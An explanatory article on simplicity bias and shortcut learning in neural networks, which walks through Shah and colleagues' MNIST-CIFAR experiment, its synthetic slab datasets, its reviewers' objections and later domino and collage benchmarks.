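# Simplicity bias and shortcut learning in neural networks, and the MNIST-CIFAR tests

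## What simplicity bias and shortcut learning mean

Simplicity bias is the tendency of trained neural networks to compute simple functions of their input even when more complicated functions would fit the data equally well. Shortcut learning is a related failure in which a network learns a rule that works on its training data, and on test data of the same kind, but stops working when conditions change. Researchers study the two together because the easiest rule that fits a dataset is often not the one its makers intended. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) made this connection measurable by joining a handwritten digit and a photograph into one image, with each half revealing the label. They found that networks relied on the digit alone.

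### Cows on grass

Suppose someone wants a program that tells photographs of cows from photographs of camels. Such a program is a classifier, a function that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one of the labels. A neural network does this with many layers of simple arithmetic, whose adjustable numbers are its weights. The last layer gives each class a score, the logit, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities:

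$$p(\text{cow}) = \frac{e^{z_{\text{cow}}}}{e^{z_{\text{cow}}} + e^{z_{\text{camel}}}}$$

Equal logits give each animal a probability of one half. A cow logit that is five points higher gives the cow 99.3%.

The loss is a number that measures how wrong the network is during training. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct label. For a photograph of a cow, the cross-entropy is 0.69 when the two logits are equal and 0.007 when the cow logit is five higher than the other. Gradient descent calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the common version, uses a small random batch of the training pictures for each step.

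This procedure can lower the loss by using any feature, meaning any property of the picture that helps to predict the label, whether or not it is part of the animal. If most of the cows stand in pasture and most of the camels in desert, then both the colour of the ground and the shape of the animal are features.

The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the two logits are equal and the predicted label flips. An example's margin is its distance from this boundary. Suppose each photograph is reduced to two measurements, the greenness of the ground and the cow-likeness of the outline, and both are +1 for the training cows and −1 for the training camels. A boundary that depends only on greenness lies at distance 1 from every training example. One that weighs both measurements equally lies about 1.41 away (the square root of 2), so it takes a larger disturbance to push a picture across.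 Both boundaries classify the training set perfectly, but neither a perfect training score nor a large margin guarantees correct answers on new kinds of pictures. A cow on sand has greenness −1 and outline +1, so the greenness boundary labels it a camel and the equal-weight boundary passes exactly through it. A boundary that depends only on outline classifies it correctly.

The cow on sand is an example of distribution shift, in which the pictures a classifier is used on come from a different mix of circumstances than the pictures it was trained on. The example goes back to *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), which reported the results of giving three photographs of cows to ClarifAI, an online image-labelling service. For cows in a pasture, the service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For two seaside pictures, the top five labels included water and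 beach but not cow. Three photographs are only anecdotal evidence, and the example has been exaggerated in later accounts. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) presented the cow-and-camel network as a thought experiment, but *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) described it as a network that Beery and colleagues had trained.

Beery and colleagues took their measurements on pictures of wild animals from camera traps, which are fixed cameras that fire when something warm or moving passes. The background at each site therefore hardly changes. They trained a network on pictures from some sites in the American Southwest, then tested it on pictures from other days at those sites and on pictures from new sites. The error was 19.06% at the familiar sites and 41.04% at the new ones, although the mix of species was similar. Cropping the pictures to the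 animal lowered the errors to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the error at new sites was still more than double, so the scenery around the animal cannot be the whole cause. Lighting and camera type also differ from site to site.

### Digits, cars and trucks

Most experiments on simplicity bias use images from two older datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10. MNIST contains 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10, published in 2009, contains 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes that include automobiles and trucks.

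Telling a zero from a one is among the easiest image classification tasks. The digits are centred, similar in size and on a blank background. A one fills the middle of the frame, which a zero leaves empty, so a weighted sum of a few pixels separates nearly all of them. No such sum works for cars and trucks, because they vary in colour, angle and background, and images of both contain wheels, windows and roads. A useful rule has to combine many pixels, and what each pixel indicates depends on the others. Shah and colleagues report that networks reach 100% accuracy using the digits, whereas GoogLeNet, a standard image network of the time, reached 95.4% when trained on the cars and trucks alone. The car-or-truck feature is therefore harder to use and has slightly less predictive power, meaning the best accuracy obtainable from that feature alone.

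### What counts as a shortcut

The standard definition comes from Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They define a shortcut as a decision rule that passes a test drawn from the training distribution but fails when conditions change. They classify decision rules by which tests they pass. Many rules do not even fit the training set. Others overfit, which means they fit the training set and nothing else. For example, a program that stored every training photograph with its label would be perfect on those photographs and useless on a new one. A rule that goes by the colour of the ground is a shortcut, because it also works on new photographs from the same source but fails on photographs taken at the beach. A rule that goes by the shape of the animal works on the beach photographs too, and Geirhos and colleagues call it the intended solution.

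Ordinary benchmarks cannot distinguish the last two rules, because their makers usually shuffle all the data and split it at random into a training set and a test set. MNIST's source material, for example, came from two groups of writers, US Census Bureau employees and high-school students, and its makers mixed them so that both sets would contain similar writers. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that shuffling destroys the information about what stays the same across writers or places, which is needed to recognise a spurious link.

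Geirhos and colleagues also built a small example, training a three-layer network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could therefore classify the images by shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It did well on new images with the same layout but dropped to random guessing when position no longer predicted the label, which showed that it had learned position. *Shortcuts*, an essay in The Gradient by three of the same researchers, concludes that the training data gave the network no reason to prefer shape, as people do.

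How easy a rule is to learn depends on the network as well as the data. The star-and-moon network was fully connected, so each pixel position had its own weights. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole image, and Geirhos and colleagues note that this design would have prevented the network from learning the position rule. They also list the loss function and the optimiser as influences.

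Whether a feature is a shortcut depends on how conditions change. Ground colour would be a good feature for recognising cows in a country where every cow stands on grass and always will. A feature is core if its link to the label holds under the change in question, and spurious if it does not. Arjovsky and colleagues put the same idea in terms of environments. If 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand in green pasture, and 90% in another's, the link between cows and grass is strong but unstable. A learning algorithm can detect this instability, and drop the feature because of it, if it compares the two countries instead of pooling their photographs.

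### Why simplicity first looked like a virtue

Researchers first saw simplicity bias as a benefit, because it could help explain why neural networks generalize. By 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues had shown that large networks can fit a training set whose labels are random. SGD can therefore find rules that fit the training data but don't predict new data, and it was a puzzle why networks trained on real data seldom learn such rules.

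Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, found that networks learn patterns shared by many examples before they memorise exceptions. They replaced between 20% and 80% of the training labels in MNIST and CIFAR-10 with random ones and tracked accuracy on clean held-out data. Accuracy peaked before the network had fitted the training set, then fell as the network memorised the false labels. They also measured the complexity of the learned function by counting the examples for which a tiny change to the pixels would flip the prediction. That count rose during training, and rose steeply when the network began to fit noise. The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) describes the evidence for this order of learning as sufficient. Arpit and colleagues said it remained unclear to them why the solutions generalise.

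Two years later Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, asked how much of a network's early success a linear classifier could account for, that is, one that only takes a weighted sum of the pixels. Write $F$ for the network's prediction, $L$ for the linear classifier's and $Y$ for the true label. The mutual information $I(F;Y)$ is the amount that the prediction reveals about the label, and $I(F;Y|L)$ is what it still reveals to someone who already knows $L$. The difference is the share of the network's success that the linear classifier explains:

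$$\mu_Y(F;L) = I(F;Y) - I(F;Y|L)$$

In one task, Nakkiran and colleagues trained a network to separate the first five classes of CIFAR-10 from the last five. When the network first matched the accuracy of a linear classifier, that classifier explained 80% of the network's performance, compared with 31% for a random classifier of equal accuracy. The network then improved by learning non-linear functions, but it kept the linear part even when training continued until it fitted every training example. The researchers took this as a partial explanation of good generalisation, because the network learns a simple rule that works on new data and keeps it while fitting the noise.

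The same finding describes a problem when the simple rule is "green means cow", because a network that learns to use the ground colour early and keeps using it is relying on a shortcut. Shah and colleagues complained that earlier work had only praised simplicity bias, and that the theory behind that view dealt with data in which all the predictive features were simple.

A network that learns the simple feature first may still learn others later. In the CIFAR-10 task, the linear classifier makes many mistakes, so the network can still reduce its loss by learning a more complicated function. But if grass identifies every cow in the training set, a network that has learned to detect grass can reduce its loss only slightly by also learning the animal's outline. Extreme simplicity bias means relying only on the simplest predictive feature and not responding to the others. The 2017 and 2019 results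 do not establish that networks do this.

### Simple features and spurious features

A feature can be simple or spurious without being both. Shah and colleagues hypothesize that spurious features tend to be simple.

A simple feature can be the right one to use. For example, ink in the middle of the frame distinguishes ones from zeros. A simple feature can also be weak, as in an example from Shah and colleagues where colour separates white swans from all bears except polar bears, while shape separates them almost perfectly. A network that relied on colour would lose accuracy even if conditions never changed, so its rule would be poor without being a shortcut. In the combined images of digits and photographs, either half becomes spurious only if the experimenter breaks its link to the label at test time.

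Nor does a shortcut have to be simple. Geirhos and colleagues cite networks that exploit fine, high-frequency patterns almost invisible to the human eye. And a spurious feature can win for reasons that have nothing to do with simplicity, as a small regression problem in *Invariant Risk Minimization* shows. A cause $X_1$ produces an outcome $Y$ with noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and $Y$ in turn produces a side effect $X_2$ with noise of variance 1. Least-squares regression on both variables gives

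$$\hat{Y} = \frac{1}{\sigma^2+1}\,X_1 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+1}\,X_2$$

With $\sigma^2 = 10$, the side effect $X_2$ gets a weight of 0.91 and the cause gets 0.09. Both features enter linearly, so neither is simpler. The regression relies mostly on $X_2$ because $X_2$ predicts $Y$ more accurately in the training data, and it fails when something changes $X_2$ without changing $Y$. An experiment on simplicity bias has to rule out greater predictive power as the reason a model relies on a feature, so its design must take into account how predictive each feature is.

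"Simple" itself has several measures, and they can disagree:

- Linear pieces: the smallest number of straight segments that a decision boundary needs to get the best accuracy from a feature.
- Frequency: how rapidly the output of a function varies as the input changes, slow variation being simple.
- Description length: the number of bits needed to state a model and then the labels given that model.
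- Availability: how easily a network can extract a feature from the input, as distinct from how well the feature predicts the label.

A toy dataset in *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) shows that two signals can need the same number of linear pieces but differ in availability. It represents cows and camels as numbers, with the animal signal scaled to 0.01 and the background signal to 1. One linear piece is enough for either signal, but a network needs very large weights to use the animal signal, so the background signal is much more available.

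Researchers have offered three explanations for why a network would rely on the simple feature rather than the complex one. The first is gradient starvation, in which the feature learned first fits the examples so well that the remaining loss is too small for the network to learn the others. The second is that networks settle on the simplest function that fits the labels, partly because their design favours such functions before training starts. The third is that the network learns the complex feature and represents it in its internal activations, but the feature barely affects the final output.

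## The MNIST-CIFAR experiment of 2020

All three explanations are meant to account for Shah and colleagues' finding that networks ignored a complex feature when a simple one also predicted the label. To show this, an experimenter must know which features predict the label and which is simpler, and be able to change one without changing the other. Ordinary photographs do not allow this, so Shah and colleagues built their own datasets, some from images and some from numbers.

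### Joining digits to photographs

Each image in the MNIST-CIFAR dataset consists of a handwritten digit above a photograph. In one class the digit is always a zero and the photograph always shows an automobile, and in the other the digit is always a one and the photograph always shows a truck, so a network can predict the label from either half. MNIST digits are smaller than CIFAR-10 photographs and have no colour, so Shah and colleagues put a black border around each digit and copied its grey values into the red, green and blue channels. The finished image is 32 pixels wide and 64 tall, with three colour channels, which makes 6,144 numbers.

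Shah and colleagues report 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, but do not explain how they paired the halves. CIFAR-10 has too few photographs of automobiles and trucks for each image to contain a different one. *Do We Need Zero Training Loss After Achieving Zero Training Error?* (2020) lists 5,000 training photographs and 1,000 test photographs per class, so two classes supply only 10,000 and 2,000. If the stated sizes are right, each photograph appears in about five images, under different digits. Alternatively, the figures may describe the whole of CIFAR-10, whose ten classes also total 50,000 and 10,000. Reuse would not favour the digits much, because MNIST has only about 12,000 training images of zeros and ones, and they would have to recur as well. But the networks would have learned from far fewer different photographs than the stated size suggests.

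Two more versions of the dataset tested whether the result depended on the choice of classes. One pairs the digits one and four with automobiles and trucks, and the other pairs the digits zero and one with airplanes and ships.

### Counting the complexity of a feature

Few people would dispute that zeros and ones are easier to tell apart than cars and trucks, but nothing in the picture dataset measures how much easier. Shah and colleagues therefore also made synthetic datasets in which the complexity of each feature is a known number. An example in these datasets is a list of 50 numbers, or coordinates, and each coordinate is a feature of one of three kinds:

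- A linear coordinate lies between 0.1 and 1 for positive examples and between −1 and −0.1 for negative ones, so its sign gives the label.
- A noisy linear coordinate does the same for most examples, but for a fraction $p$ of them it takes a random value between −0.1 and 0.1 that carries no information about the label. Its predictive power is $1 - p/2$, because a guess is right for half of the uninformative cases.
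- A *k*-slab coordinate places the examples in *k* separate intervals, or slabs, which belong to the two classes in turn. In a 3-slab, the negative examples lie in the middle and the positive ones at both ends.

A slab coordinate determines the label as fully as a linear coordinate does, but no single cut-off on it separates the two classes. On a 3-slab, the best cut-off correctly classifies all the negative examples and half of the positive ones, for an accuracy of 75%.

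Simplicity here means the number of linear pieces, with fewer being simpler. The graph of the classifier's score against the coordinate is made of straight segments, and a score above zero means "positive". The score must cross zero at each of the *k* − 1 borders between *k* slabs, and each segment can cross only once, so the graph needs *k* − 1 segments. A linear coordinate needs one, a 3-slab needs two (a V shape), a 5-slab needs four and a 7-slab needs six.

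The main synthetic dataset has one linear coordinate and forty-nine 5-slabs. Another has one 5-slab and forty-nine 7-slabs, so even its simplest feature is non-linear. By default, all the coordinates run from −1 to 1 and have the same gap of 0.2 between neighbouring groups of opposite class, so the simple feature is no larger or more cleanly separated than the others. Before training, Shah and colleagues randomly rotated the data in its 50-dimensional space, so each number the network received was a mixture of all the features.

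In MNIST-CIFAR, the digit corresponds to the linear coordinate and the photograph corresponds to the slabs. This is only an analogy, because nobody counted how many linear pieces a rule for telling cars from trucks needs.

### Shuffling one half

To find out which half a trained network uses, Shah and colleagues replaced one half of each test image with the same half of another test image, chosen at random, and kept the original label. Randomised accuracy is how often the network is still right:

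$$\text{randomised accuracy} = \Pr\big[f(\tilde{x}_{\text{digit}},\, x_{\text{photo}}) = y\big]$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $y$ the label, $x_{\text{photo}}$ the original photograph and $\tilde{x}_{\text{digit}}$ a digit from a random example. Half of the replacement digits match the label by chance, so a network that uses only the digit scores 50%. A network that uses only the photograph keeps its original accuracy.

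Accuracy can miss a weak reliance on the other half, however. Take a single score that is positive for the truck class and negative for the automobile class. Suppose that a one adds 10 to it and a zero subtracts 10, while a truck adds 2 and an automobile subtracts 2. On ordinary test images the score is always +12 or −12, and the network is always right. Shuffling the digits produces four equally common cases:

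| Photograph (gives the label) | Digit after shuffling | Score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | One | +12 | Right |
| Truck | Zero | −8 | Wrong |
| Automobile | One | +8 | Wrong |
| Automobile | Zero | −12 | Right |

The randomised accuracy is 50%, as it would be if the photograph had no effect, but the order of the scores shows that it does have one. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is a common measure of this effect. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen truck image scores higher than a randomly chosen automobile image, with ties counting as half. A truck image at +12 outscores both kinds of automobile image, and a truck image at −8 outscores one of the two. The truck image therefore scores higher in three of the four pairs, and the AUC is 0.75. If the network used only the digit, the scores would be +10 and −10 whatever the photograph showed, and the AUC would be 0.50.

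Shah and colleagues instead define AUC as the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of positive predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of positive examples that the classifier finds. The curve plots precision against recall as the cut-off changes. In the example, this area is about 0.83 by the usual step-by-step formula. When the two classes are equally common, both definitions give 0.50 for a useless score and 1.00 for a perfect one, so the choice matters little for results close to those values.

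A perfect AUC on the opposite test, which shuffles the photographs and keeps the digits, does not prove that a network ignores the photographs. In the same example, the scores are +12 or +8 for every image of a one and −12 or −8 for every image of a zero. Accuracy stays at 100% and the AUC at 1.00, even though the photographs still affect the scores. Shah and colleagues looked for two better kinds of evidence, an AUC of 0.50 after shuffling the digits and scores that do not change when the photographs do.

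### The networks used only the digit

They trained four convolutional networks, all standard designs for recognising images at the time. Each reached 100% accuracy on MNIST-CIFAR. With the photographs shuffled, the AUC was 1.00 for every network and every pairing of classes. With the digits shuffled, it fell almost to the level of chance:

| Network | Zero/one with automobile/truck | One/four with automobile/truck | Zero/one with airplane/ship |
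|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| ResNet50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.54 |

GoogLeNet reached 95.4% accuracy on automobiles and trucks alone, so the photographs were not too hard to use. Shah and colleagues also plotted the logits, and shuffling the photographs left their distribution almost unchanged. This rules out an effect as large as the one in the worked example. A few entries in the table are slightly above 0.50, the highest being 0.54 with a reported spread of 0.01, so the photograph may have had a very small influence on some networks. It is therefore safer to say that the networks used essentially only the digit than to say that they used only the digit.

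A one never appears above an automobile in training, because the two belong to different classes, yet the networks classified such images as confidently as normal ones. Shah and colleagues point out that some methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs monitor a network's logits or probabilities, and that these methods would miss this kind of change because it leaves the logits unchanged.

Experiments on synthetic data, which allowed more control, had the same result. Shah and colleagues tested fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, each with one or two layers. The networks' AUC fell to between 0.49 and 0.51 when the simplest coordinate was shuffled, but was 1.00 when all the others were shuffled together. When the simplest coordinate was removed from the data, networks trained on the same number of examples learned the slabs and reached 100% accuracy, so the original networks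 had been large enough, and had enough data, to learn them. Even with 249 slabs and only one linear coordinate, a network with 2,000 hidden units used only the linear one. For a simpler dataset, with one linear coordinate and one 3-slab, Shah and colleagues proved that a network with a single hidden layer puts nearly all its weight on the linear coordinate.

Based on these results, "The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks" called the bias extreme, a claim that earlier work on the order in which networks learn patterns could not support.

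"The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks" also reports adversarial attacks on the trained networks. An adversarial perturbation is a small edit to an input that changes the prediction, and a universal perturbation is a single pattern that does this for many inputs. For DenseNet121 on MNIST-CIFAR, 99.3% of the pattern's strength fell on the digit half, where it altered only a few pixels. On the two main synthetic datasets, 99.6% and 99.9% fell on the simplest coordinate. This is separate evidence that the photograph has little effect on the prediction, because an attack searching for the smallest effective change would have used the photograph's pixels if a smaller change there had worked.

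Shah and colleagues connect this weakness to the margin. Using both measurements in the cow-and-camel example multiplied the margin by 1.41, and with 50 equally good coordinates the factor is the square root of 50, or about seven. A network that combined all the coordinates would withstand much larger perturbations than one that relied on the simplest. The networks had the capacity to learn a boundary with this larger margin, but training led them to one with a small margin. On the synthetic data, networks of different designs were vulnerable to nearly the same pattern, which Shah and colleagues offer as a reason why an attack designed for one network often works on another.

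### When the simple feature is less accurate

In the experiments so far, a network that used only the simple feature classified every example correctly. Shah and colleagues therefore built a dataset on which such a network would make mistakes. It has one noisy linear coordinate with $p = 0.1$, which allows at most 95% accuracy on its own, and forty-nine 7-slabs, each of which predicts the label perfectly. They trained six fully connected networks on 40,000 examples. To make the test fair, they tried 180 combinations of learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay (a penalty that keeps the weights small) for each network, and kept the combination that did best on separate validation data.

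The selected networks reached between 94.0% and 94.9% accuracy on test data, although 100% was possible. Shuffling the noisy coordinate reduced their accuracy to 50%. Networks of the same sizes reached about 100% when trained on the slabs alone.

Randomised accuracy alone could have hidden a weak use of the slabs, for the reason shown in the worked example, but the test accuracy here should reveal it. In a tenth of the examples, the noisy coordinate is close to zero and carries no information. Even a small contribution from the slabs should classify many of these examples correctly and raise the test accuracy above 95%, but none of the six networks exceeded that figure.

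The networks' training accuracy was between 98.4% and 99.9%, well above the 95% that the noisy coordinate can explain. They had memorised most of the examples that a rule based on this coordinate misclassifies, although a rule based on any one of the slabs would have classified every example correctly. Once a network has memorised these exceptions, its training loss is low, and learning the slabs would reduce it little further. Shah and colleagues also mention that with stronger weight decay than in their search, the networks could not memorise the noise. These networks remained at 95% on both training and test data even after 10 million updates, and still had not learned the slabs. However, a strong penalty on large weights may itself make a 7-slab rule hard to learn, so this case does not show whether memorisation is what keeps networks from learning the slabs.

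This experiment is the basis for Shah and colleagues' claim that simplicity bias can reduce accuracy even when conditions do not change. This experiment and a similar one with ensembles, described below, used only synthetic data.

### Changes that did not remove the bias

Shah and colleagues varied many parts of the training to see whether the bias would go away. They ran fewer of these tests on images than a quick reading of the results might suggest:

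| What they varied | Synthetic data | MNIST-CIFAR |
|---|---|---|
| Network design | Yes | Yes |
| Pairing of classes | Not applicable | Yes |
| Optimiser | Yes | No |
| Activation function | Yes | No |
| Dropout and weight decay | Yes | No |
| Number of complex features | Yes | No |
| Ensembles | Yes | No |
| Adversarial training | Yes | Yes |

Shah and colleagues trained networks with SGD and two variants, Adam and RMSProp, which adjust the step size separately for each weight. They combined each optimiser with four activation functions, the non-linear operations between a network's layers, and tested them on two datasets. In all 24 combinations, the AUC after shuffling the simplest coordinate was between 0.495 and 0.502. Dropout, which switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step, made no difference at rates of 5% and 10%. Shah and colleagues write that dropout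 has a negligible effect on the image datasets too, but they give figures only for synthetic data. The only change that helped somewhat was starting training from weights that already used the slabs.

An ensemble is a group of separately trained networks whose predictions are combined. It can correct its members' mistakes only if they make different ones. To test this, Shah and colleagues used data with a much noisier linear coordinate, which allowed only 75% accuracy, and 7-slabs, which allowed perfect accuracy. Every network relied on the noisy coordinate and got the same examples wrong, so ensembles of three, five and ten networks all stayed at 75%. On data with only 5-slabs, different networks happened to settle on different slabs. Single networks had about 75% accuracy on this data because Shah and colleagues had kept the training set small, and ensembles of five and ten improved on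 this by roughly 15% and 20%. Such an ensemble can therefore combine several equally simple features, but it does not add a more complex one.

Adversarial training seems a more promising remedy. At each step, the training examples are altered to raise the loss, within a fixed size limit, and the network is trained on the altered versions. This should favour boundaries with a large margin, and a network can get a larger margin by using more features. Shah and colleagues tested it on 20-dimensional data with ten 5-slabs and ten 7-slabs, with wider gaps in the 7-slabs. A network that used all twenty coordinates could withstand perturbations of up to 0.62, and one that used only the 5-slabs could withstand up to 0.30. With limits up to 0.25, a network with 1,000 units in each hidden layer became fully robust by combining 5-slabs, but it ignored the 7-slabs. From 0.30 upwards, where it would have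 needed the 7-slabs, training failed and accuracy fell to 50%.

The image version of this test is harder to interpret. Shah and colleagues trained three of the four networks adversarially on MNIST-CIFAR, allowing the attack to shift every pixel value by up to 0.3. Accuracy on attacked images rose from almost zero to between 98.1% and 99.1%. They conclude that the networks still ignored the photographs, citing a column headed "CIFAR10-Randomized Accuracy". The values in that column are between 0.493 and 0.501 for both the ordinary and the adversarially trained networks. But if a network ignores the photographs, shuffling them should leave its accuracy near 1.00. Read literally, the column would mean that the networks depended on the photographs, which contradicts both the paper's text and its other results.

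The most likely explanation is that the column has the wrong heading. A network that relies on the digit would have accuracy near 0.50 after the digits were shuffled. But if the column reports that accuracy, it supports less than the text claims. Randomised accuracy of 50% is compatible with a weak reliance on the photograph, as the worked example showed, and Shah and colleagues give no AUC for the adversarially trained networks. Also, if pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, an attack that shifts them by 0.3 damages a colour photograph far more than a white digit on a black background. Adversarial training may then have discouraged use of the photograph for a reason unrelated to simplicity.

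### What the experiment leaves open

The networks ignored the photograph without losing accuracy on test images like those in training, because the digit alone gave 100% accuracy on MNIST-CIFAR. Using both halves would have given a larger margin, but ordinary training does not directly maximize the margin. The result is therefore evidence about which feature networks tend to use when either would be enough. It does not show whether they fail to use a complex feature when they need it, a question that only the experiments with a noisy linear coordinate address.

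The stopping rule makes this limit more serious. Shah and colleagues allowed up to 500 passes through the training data but stopped as soon as the training loss fell below 0.01, which for cross-entropy corresponds to a probability of about 99% for the correct label. A network can reach that level quickly from zeros and ones, and training then ended when the network might have begun to use the photograph. The experiment therefore does not show whether it would have done so with more training.

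The two halves also differ in more than simplicity. The digit has slightly more predictive power than the photograph, and its strong contrast and fixed position give it greater availability. In the published reviews of the paper by Shah and colleagues, one of the four reviewers for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted it, asked whether MNIST is necessarily less complex than CIFAR-10. The reviewer called the assumption intuitive but not otherwise justified, and added that the paper has no method for measuring simplicity except in datasets built for the purpose. The slab data address part of this objection, since their features have equal predictive power, similar scale and a known number of linear pieces. But they cannot show which of the differences between a digit and a photograph mattered in MNIST-CIFAR.

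The same reviewer objected to using constructed datasets at all. Under the "no free lunch" theorems, no learning algorithm is better than every other on all possible data, so for any algorithm biased toward simplicity, someone can build a dataset on which it does badly. This is a good argument against concluding from the noisy-linear experiment that simplicity bias often lowers accuracy in practice. It is a weaker argument against the observation itself, because the theorems do not imply that a network able to learn any of fifty features will rely on the only unreliable one. Another reviewer also wondered how much the synthetic data reveal about real distributions, but found the combined images especially interesting because they are more realistic.

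Shah and colleagues attribute the bias to SGD and similar training procedures. One reviewer replied that the cross-entropy loss might be responsible, citing earlier work by Jacobsen and colleagues in which a modified loss led networks to learn more than the simplest solution. The reviewer also suggested running the test with different starting weights. According to the reviewer's later note, Shah and colleagues promised experiments on both points. Their published appendix includes the experiment on starting weights but no comparison of loss functions. Their proof uses the hinge loss, which suggests that the bias can also appear under losses other than cross-entropy.

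Most of the criticism concerned the breadth of the claims. The reviewer who had praised the combined images complained that Shah and colleagues wrote too often that simplicity bias "explains" the failures of neural networks. This reviewer lowered the paper's score after deciding that their reply had not dealt with the problem. A third reviewer, who had found no weaknesses at first, later agreed that parts of the paper needed more caution. The sceptical reviewer raised the score by one point, partly because Shah and colleagues had promised to acknowledge that their results apply to specific, constructed datasets.

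The published version is more cautious in some places than in others. In the abstract, Shah and colleagues write only that extreme simplicity bias "could" explain why small perturbations and mild changes of conditions degrade performance so much. They present the wider relevance of their findings as a conjecture. Later they write that poor performance under changed conditions "can be easily explained" by the bias. Their experiments cannot support that claim, since they did not test a network on a natural dataset with a known spurious feature. They are more careful about remedies. They claim only that ensembles and adversarial training fail on the datasets they proposed, and they state that their unsuccessful search through 180 settings does not prove that SGD and its variants cannot overcome the bias.

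## Later benchmarks that join two or more images

Shah and colleagues joined two images, used two classes, and made both halves indicate the same class in every training example. Later researchers changed each of these choices, and some changes altered the outcome. Unless noted otherwise, the results below come from plain training, which lowers the loss on the training labels without any added method to discourage shortcuts.

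### Collages of four images

*Evading the Simplicity Bias* (Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2021) uses collages of four image blocks, one each from MNIST, CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). The task has two classes. In training, the class determines which of two categories from its dataset each block shows, so any one block is enough to predict the label.

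There are four test sets, one for each block. In each set, a single block keeps its link to the label, and the other three show one of their two categories at random. To learn what was attainable, Teney and colleagues first trained a fully connected network on collages in which only one block carried information. They then trained 32 networks on the full collages from different random starting weights, and recorded the best score that any of the 32 reached on each test:

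| Block | Accuracy when only this block is informative | Best of 32 networks trained on full collages |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| SVHN | 89.7% | 50.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 77.4% | 51.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 68.7% | 50.1% |

Even the best of the 32 networks was close to guessing on every block except the digit. But the first column shows that this kind of network could classify only 68.7% of new collages from the CIFAR-10 block, so the networks may have relied on the digit partly because it was more predictive, as well as simpler. The SVHN result is stronger evidence of simplicity bias, because the networks barely used a block that could have given them almost 90% accuracy.

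These tests also favour networks that specialise. A network that read all four blocks perfectly and took a majority vote, breaking ties at random, would be right 68.75% of the time on each test, because one vote would be right and the other three random. A middling score on all four tests can therefore come from a network that uses all four blocks. The plain networks instead scored perfectly on one test and at chance on the other three.

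### Dominoes, and digits that are sometimes wrong

Most later work kept the two-half format, and researchers now call such images dominoes. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, built three kinds of dominoes. The top half is always a zero or a one. The bottom half is a seven or a nine in the first kind, a coat or a dress in the second, and a car or a truck in the third. The bottom half always determines the label, while the top half matches the label in 100%, 99% or 95% of the training images.

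They sorted the test images into four groups, one for each combination of top and bottom, and reported accuracy on the worst group, which is normally one of the two in which the halves conflict. When the halves always agreed in training, a standard convolutional network scored 0%. Guessing would score about 50% on such images, so the network must have followed the digit every time. Shah and colleagues had stopped training once the loss was low, but Kirichenko and colleagues trained for 500 passes through the data and found the same reliance on the digit.

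With 99% or 95% agreement, they report that networks learned the bottom half well. The loss helps to explain the difference. If the digit agrees with the label in a share $\rho$ of the training images, a network that looks only at the digit cannot get its average cross-entropy below

$$-\rho\ln\rho-(1-\rho)\ln(1-\rho)$$

The loss that the digit cannot remove is zero at 100% agreement, 0.06 at 99% and 0.20 at 95%. So even a few conflicting images leave some loss that the network can reduce by using the photograph.

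A network can also reduce its training loss by memorising the exceptions, as Shah and colleagues' networks did with the noisy linear coordinate. That may be why a later experiment on nominally the same data came out differently. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained networks on digits joined to cars and trucks, with 95% agreement between digit and vehicle. Accuracy on the worst group was 0.81% with SGD and 14.17% with Adam, still far below chance. The rate of agreement alone therefore does not determine the outcome.

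The two designs test different things. When the digit is fully reliable, as in the 2020 experiment, the test shows only which half of the image the network prefers. Teney and colleagues call such a task underspecified, because the training data support both halves equally. A score of 0% on conflicting images counts as an error only because the experimenter has decided that the photograph is correct. When the digit is right 95% of the time and the photograph is always right, the photograph is the better predictor, so a network that still relies on the digit has failed to use the evidence in the training data. A network that relies on the photograph may still have a simplicity bias, since the better predictor could have outweighed it. A method that succeeds on one design may also fail on the other. *Agree to Disagree* (Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues, 2022) reports that methods developed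 for partly reliable spurious features fail when the feature is fully reliable.

Researchers have since varied the agreement in several ways:

- *HSFM* (2026) uses a dominoes training set with 3,592 cars beside a zero and 398 beside a one, which is about 90% agreement for cars.
- *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) adds a third cue. The top half shows a vehicle or an animal, the bottom half agrees with the label 75% of the time, and a red or green tint on the bottom half agrees with it 85%, 90% or 95% of the time.
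- *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) pairs all ten digits with the ten CIFAR-10 classes. With full agreement, the network relied mainly on the digit, and accuracy on randomly paired test images did not rise late in training. The same recipe reached about 90% on CIFAR-10 alone. The bias also appeared when the agreement in training was imperfect.

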